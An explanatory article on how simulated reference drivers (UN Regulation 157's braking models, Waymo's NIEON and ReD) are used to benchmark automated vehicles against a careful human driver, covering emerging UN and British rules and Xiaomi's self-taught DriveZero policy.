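### Two braking models in a UN regulation

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains two simple reference drivers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. These systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation uses a simulated competent and careful driver in situations where a vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals a stopped one, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

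The simpler model can only brake. Suppose it is driving at 60 km/h when a car doing 30 km/h moves over from the next lane. The modelled driver notices once that car is more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. From then on, the gap shrinks like this:

| Stage | Duration (s) | Gap lost (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 | 6.3 |
| Braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² | 0.6 | 4.5 |
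| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Total | 2.55 | 16.5 |

If the gap is less than about 16.5 metres, the collision counts as unpreventable for a human, although an automated system may still avoid it. If the driver took half a second longer to start braking, the limit would rise to 20.7 metres, and more collisions would count as unpreventable.

The other model anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. In the same scene, it starts to brake gently once the gap is below about 46 metres, if the other car is moving across fast enough to get in the way. But it never brakes harder than 6 m/s².

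In simulations of 38 near-crashes recorded in everyday driving, both models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one generally braked later. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) also found that the estimated probability that a collision is preventable depends strongly on the chosen driver model. It suggests tuning such models to the responses of real people in a driving simulator.

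### NIEON, an always attentive driver

Waymo's established reference driver is NIEON, short for "non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* defines this as someone who looks through the windscreen at the road ahead throughout the conflict and is neither sleepy nor intoxicated. Waymo acknowledges that nobody drives with this consistency.

The model combines a rule for when the driver responds with a model of the braking or swerving that follows. Response times are hard to measure in real traffic because, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, there is often no clear event that starts the clock. NIEON's clock starts when another road user first does something surprising. The response then takes longer if the evidence builds up slowly:

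$$T=a+b\,r$$

Here $T$ is the response time, $r$ is the time over which the evidence builds up, and engineers fit $a$ and $b$ to recordings of attentive drivers. With the invented values $a=0.5$ seconds and $b=0.7$, a driver responds in 0.85 seconds to a car that brakes abruptly ($r=0.5$ seconds) and in 2.6 seconds to one that drifts slowly across the lane line ($r=3$ seconds). A fixed reaction time of 1.5 seconds would be too long for the abrupt braking and too short for the gradual drift.

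NIEON has no reward function. Its engineers fitted it to when people responded, so they never had to infer what the drivers wanted.

Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* how Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark. They draw on crash data, recordings from Waymo's own testing and expert knowledge to collect conflicts that other road users start. In simulation, they compare how many collisions the car and NIEON have and how many of these cause injuries. They make the test stricter or more lenient by changing $a$, which works much like choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers.

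### Sixteen reconstructed conflicts

The main published comparison is *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), a paper for SAE International, the vehicle engineers' standards body. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a taxi service. In each simulation, the car had to respond to someone else's sudden mistake. They excluded crashes in which the car would have been hit from behind, which left 16 conflicts.

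| | Waymo's car | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON reduced the severity of five of the six collisions it did not prevent. Waymo's car left 7% of the serious injury risk, compared with 16% for NIEON, and had the lower risk in every conflict. But 16 conflicts from one area is a small sample, and Waymo's car prevented only two more collisions than NIEON. Waymo had already released the same figures in 2022, so they describe an older version of its software.

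The result also covers only part of safe driving. NIEON starts each conflict with the speed and position that Waymo's car had chosen, so the comparison begins once there is danger. Waymo reports that its car prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early to let an oncoming car turn. The comparison with NIEON leaves out these cases.

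This design could hide a fault in a worse car. Suppose a car is following half a second behind another vehicle, which brakes hard. NIEON starts with the same half-second gap and crashes too, so the car matches the reference driver even though a careful person would never have followed so closely.

### What ReD adds

In June 2026, Waymo introduced a second model, ReD ("Reference Driver"). This is the active inference model by Schumann and colleagues, whose simulated driver builds up surprise and then searches for a new plan. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts. ReD also models how they choose between braking, swerving or both, and how they revise that choice as the situation changes. According to Waymo, it can also model how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict, which would help with the close-following problem. However, Schumann and colleagues tested the model against human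 data from emergencies, not from the driving that precedes them.

Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes, and describes it as a benchmark of a careful, competent human. The company's announcement contains no results for its cars. Waymo says ReD is fully automated, without hand-coded rules or human annotation, so engineers could potentially apply it to thousands of scenarios. But in the published model, people still choose the traffic rules for each scene.

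It is also unclear how competent a driver ReD is. Schumann and colleagues matched it to people's typical responses, not to those of especially careful drivers. An engineer who wants the standard to be a driver in the top tenth of the population can't just pick the fastest tenth of ReD's runs, because the runs differ by chance, not skill. NIEON's adjustable intercept makes it easier to choose how competent the standard driver should be.

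### The competent driver in law

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027.

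The new regulation treats the competent driver as a general concept. Under a proposed text for its guidance document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer may use a reference driver, a list of expected behaviours or both. No approach is assumed to be better, but the manufacturer should explain how it applies the concept and take national differences into account.

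Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making the roads safer overall through their use. The draft principles, which the government published for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026), set the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver. The government considers this a higher standard than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk.

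The British draft relies on behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small to show reliably whether they meet it. Officials also have to decide before the cars are on the road, when crash statistics aren't yet available. A simulated reference driver can supply evidence at that stage, and the draft allows comparisons with human drivers. The data for these comparisons should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in comparable places and circumstances. A model tuned on American roads would therefore need checking before it could support an application in Britain. The consultation closes on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

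Officials in the Netherlands are considering defining a careful and competent driver more specifically, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

### Objections and replies

Waymo developed NIEON, helped to develop ReD, and builds the cars that both models are used to judge. Waymo could choose a lenient response time or leave out conflicts that its cars handle badly. It can reply that reviewers have examined both models and that it has published ReD's research code. It is also working with regulators and SAE to agree on how to use such models.

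Publishing the code is the strongest of these replies, because outsiders can run ReD through a conflict and check whether it drives like a competent person. They can't repeat the comparison with Waymo's car, because the car's software is private. The licence is also non-commercial. It allows benchmarking for research publications, but another manufacturer couldn't simply use ReD to get its own cars approved. A regulator could avoid both problems by choosing the reference driver itself and testing every manufacturer's car on conflicts that the manufacturer hasn't seen. Regulation 157 already does part of this by specifying its two models and linking to open software for one of them.

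Another objection is that NIEON represents an ideal human driver rather than an average one. A car could respond slightly worse than NIEON and still prevent many deaths, because real drivers look at their phones and fall asleep. If regulators demanded the ideal, they might delay such a car. Comparing a car with the average driver requires crash statistics. The British consultation cites research by Waymo in which the company's cars had 85% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. A regulator can use both crash statistics and a reference driver. Crash statistics include the effects of cautious driving before a conflict, which the NIEON comparison leaves out. Comparison with a reference driver can show whether the car handled a particular emergency well, even if such emergencies are too rare to appear in the statistics.

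The hardest objection is that good results in the tested conflicts may not extend to others. If a car passes 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from everything it might meet, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real test scenarios aren't a random sample. Fatal crashes between people show the situations in which people fail, while an automated car may fail where people rarely do, for instance by misreading an unusual vehicle. Kusano and colleagues reply that their collection grows as Waymo drives and converges to a representative set for a given area. Their claim covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, and the collection gives little evidence about crashes that the car itself might cause. A manufacturer needs other tests for those.

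### Cars that learn without human driving

Some recent systems learn to drive without imitating anyone, although much of the case for fitting models to drivers assumes that a car should learn from people. In *DriveZero* (2026), engineers at the carmaker Xiaomi trained a driving policy by trial and error in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, which took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. Recordings of human driving supplied the starting scenes and destinations, but the policy got no reward for driving like the recorded person. A second network, which takes only camera images as input, then learned to copy the policy's trajectories.

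The engineers wrote the reward themselves:

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac{1}{H}\prod_k q_{t,k}\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is a penalty for events such as a collision, $d_t$ is 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise, and $g_t$ is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ run from 0 to 1 and cover safety, compliance and comfort, and $H$ is the run's length of 110 steps. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a zero on any one makes the whole term zero, whereas in a linear reward a high score on another feature could make up for it.

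On the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores short planned trajectories, the camera network beat the recorded human drivers overall:

| | Human drivers | DriveZero, largest training set |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall score | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The network scored higher overall because it made more progress, though the people did better on the three safety measures. With a little more weight on safety, the people would have scored higher. Comparing a car with recorded humans therefore involves the same kind of judgement as choosing the weights in a reward. Xiaomi has also tested the policy on a small fleet of real cars, including on a crowded city road.

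Even without human demonstrations, the training still used driver models. IDM controlled most of the surrounding vehicles, and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements. Xiaomi's engineers acknowledge that such traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do, and in training for the real cars they also let the policy control some of the other vehicles. *TerraZero* (2026), from the software company Applied Intuition, trains both the car and the simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists around it without any human demonstrations. On Waymo's realism benchmark, its simulated traffic is competitive with the best self-taught traffic that also uses some human data. Self-taught agents could therefore replace IDM for some purposes in simulators.

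Driver models with internal reward functions are less suited to predicting the people around a real car, because agents that practise only with each other can develop habits that people don't share. For example, the self-taught network of Cornelisse and colleagues caused fewer collisions once its training included half an hour of human driving.

A system also still needs data from the user to learn their personal style. Xiaomi's reward contains the engineers' idea of good driving, but no information about whether a particular owner would rather wait behind a lorry or overtake it.

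If Xiaomi seeks approval under the new UN regulation, it will have to show that its car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, however the car learned to drive. The company can't get that comparison from the car's training, so it will need a reference driver, a list of expected behaviours or some other description of competent human driving.
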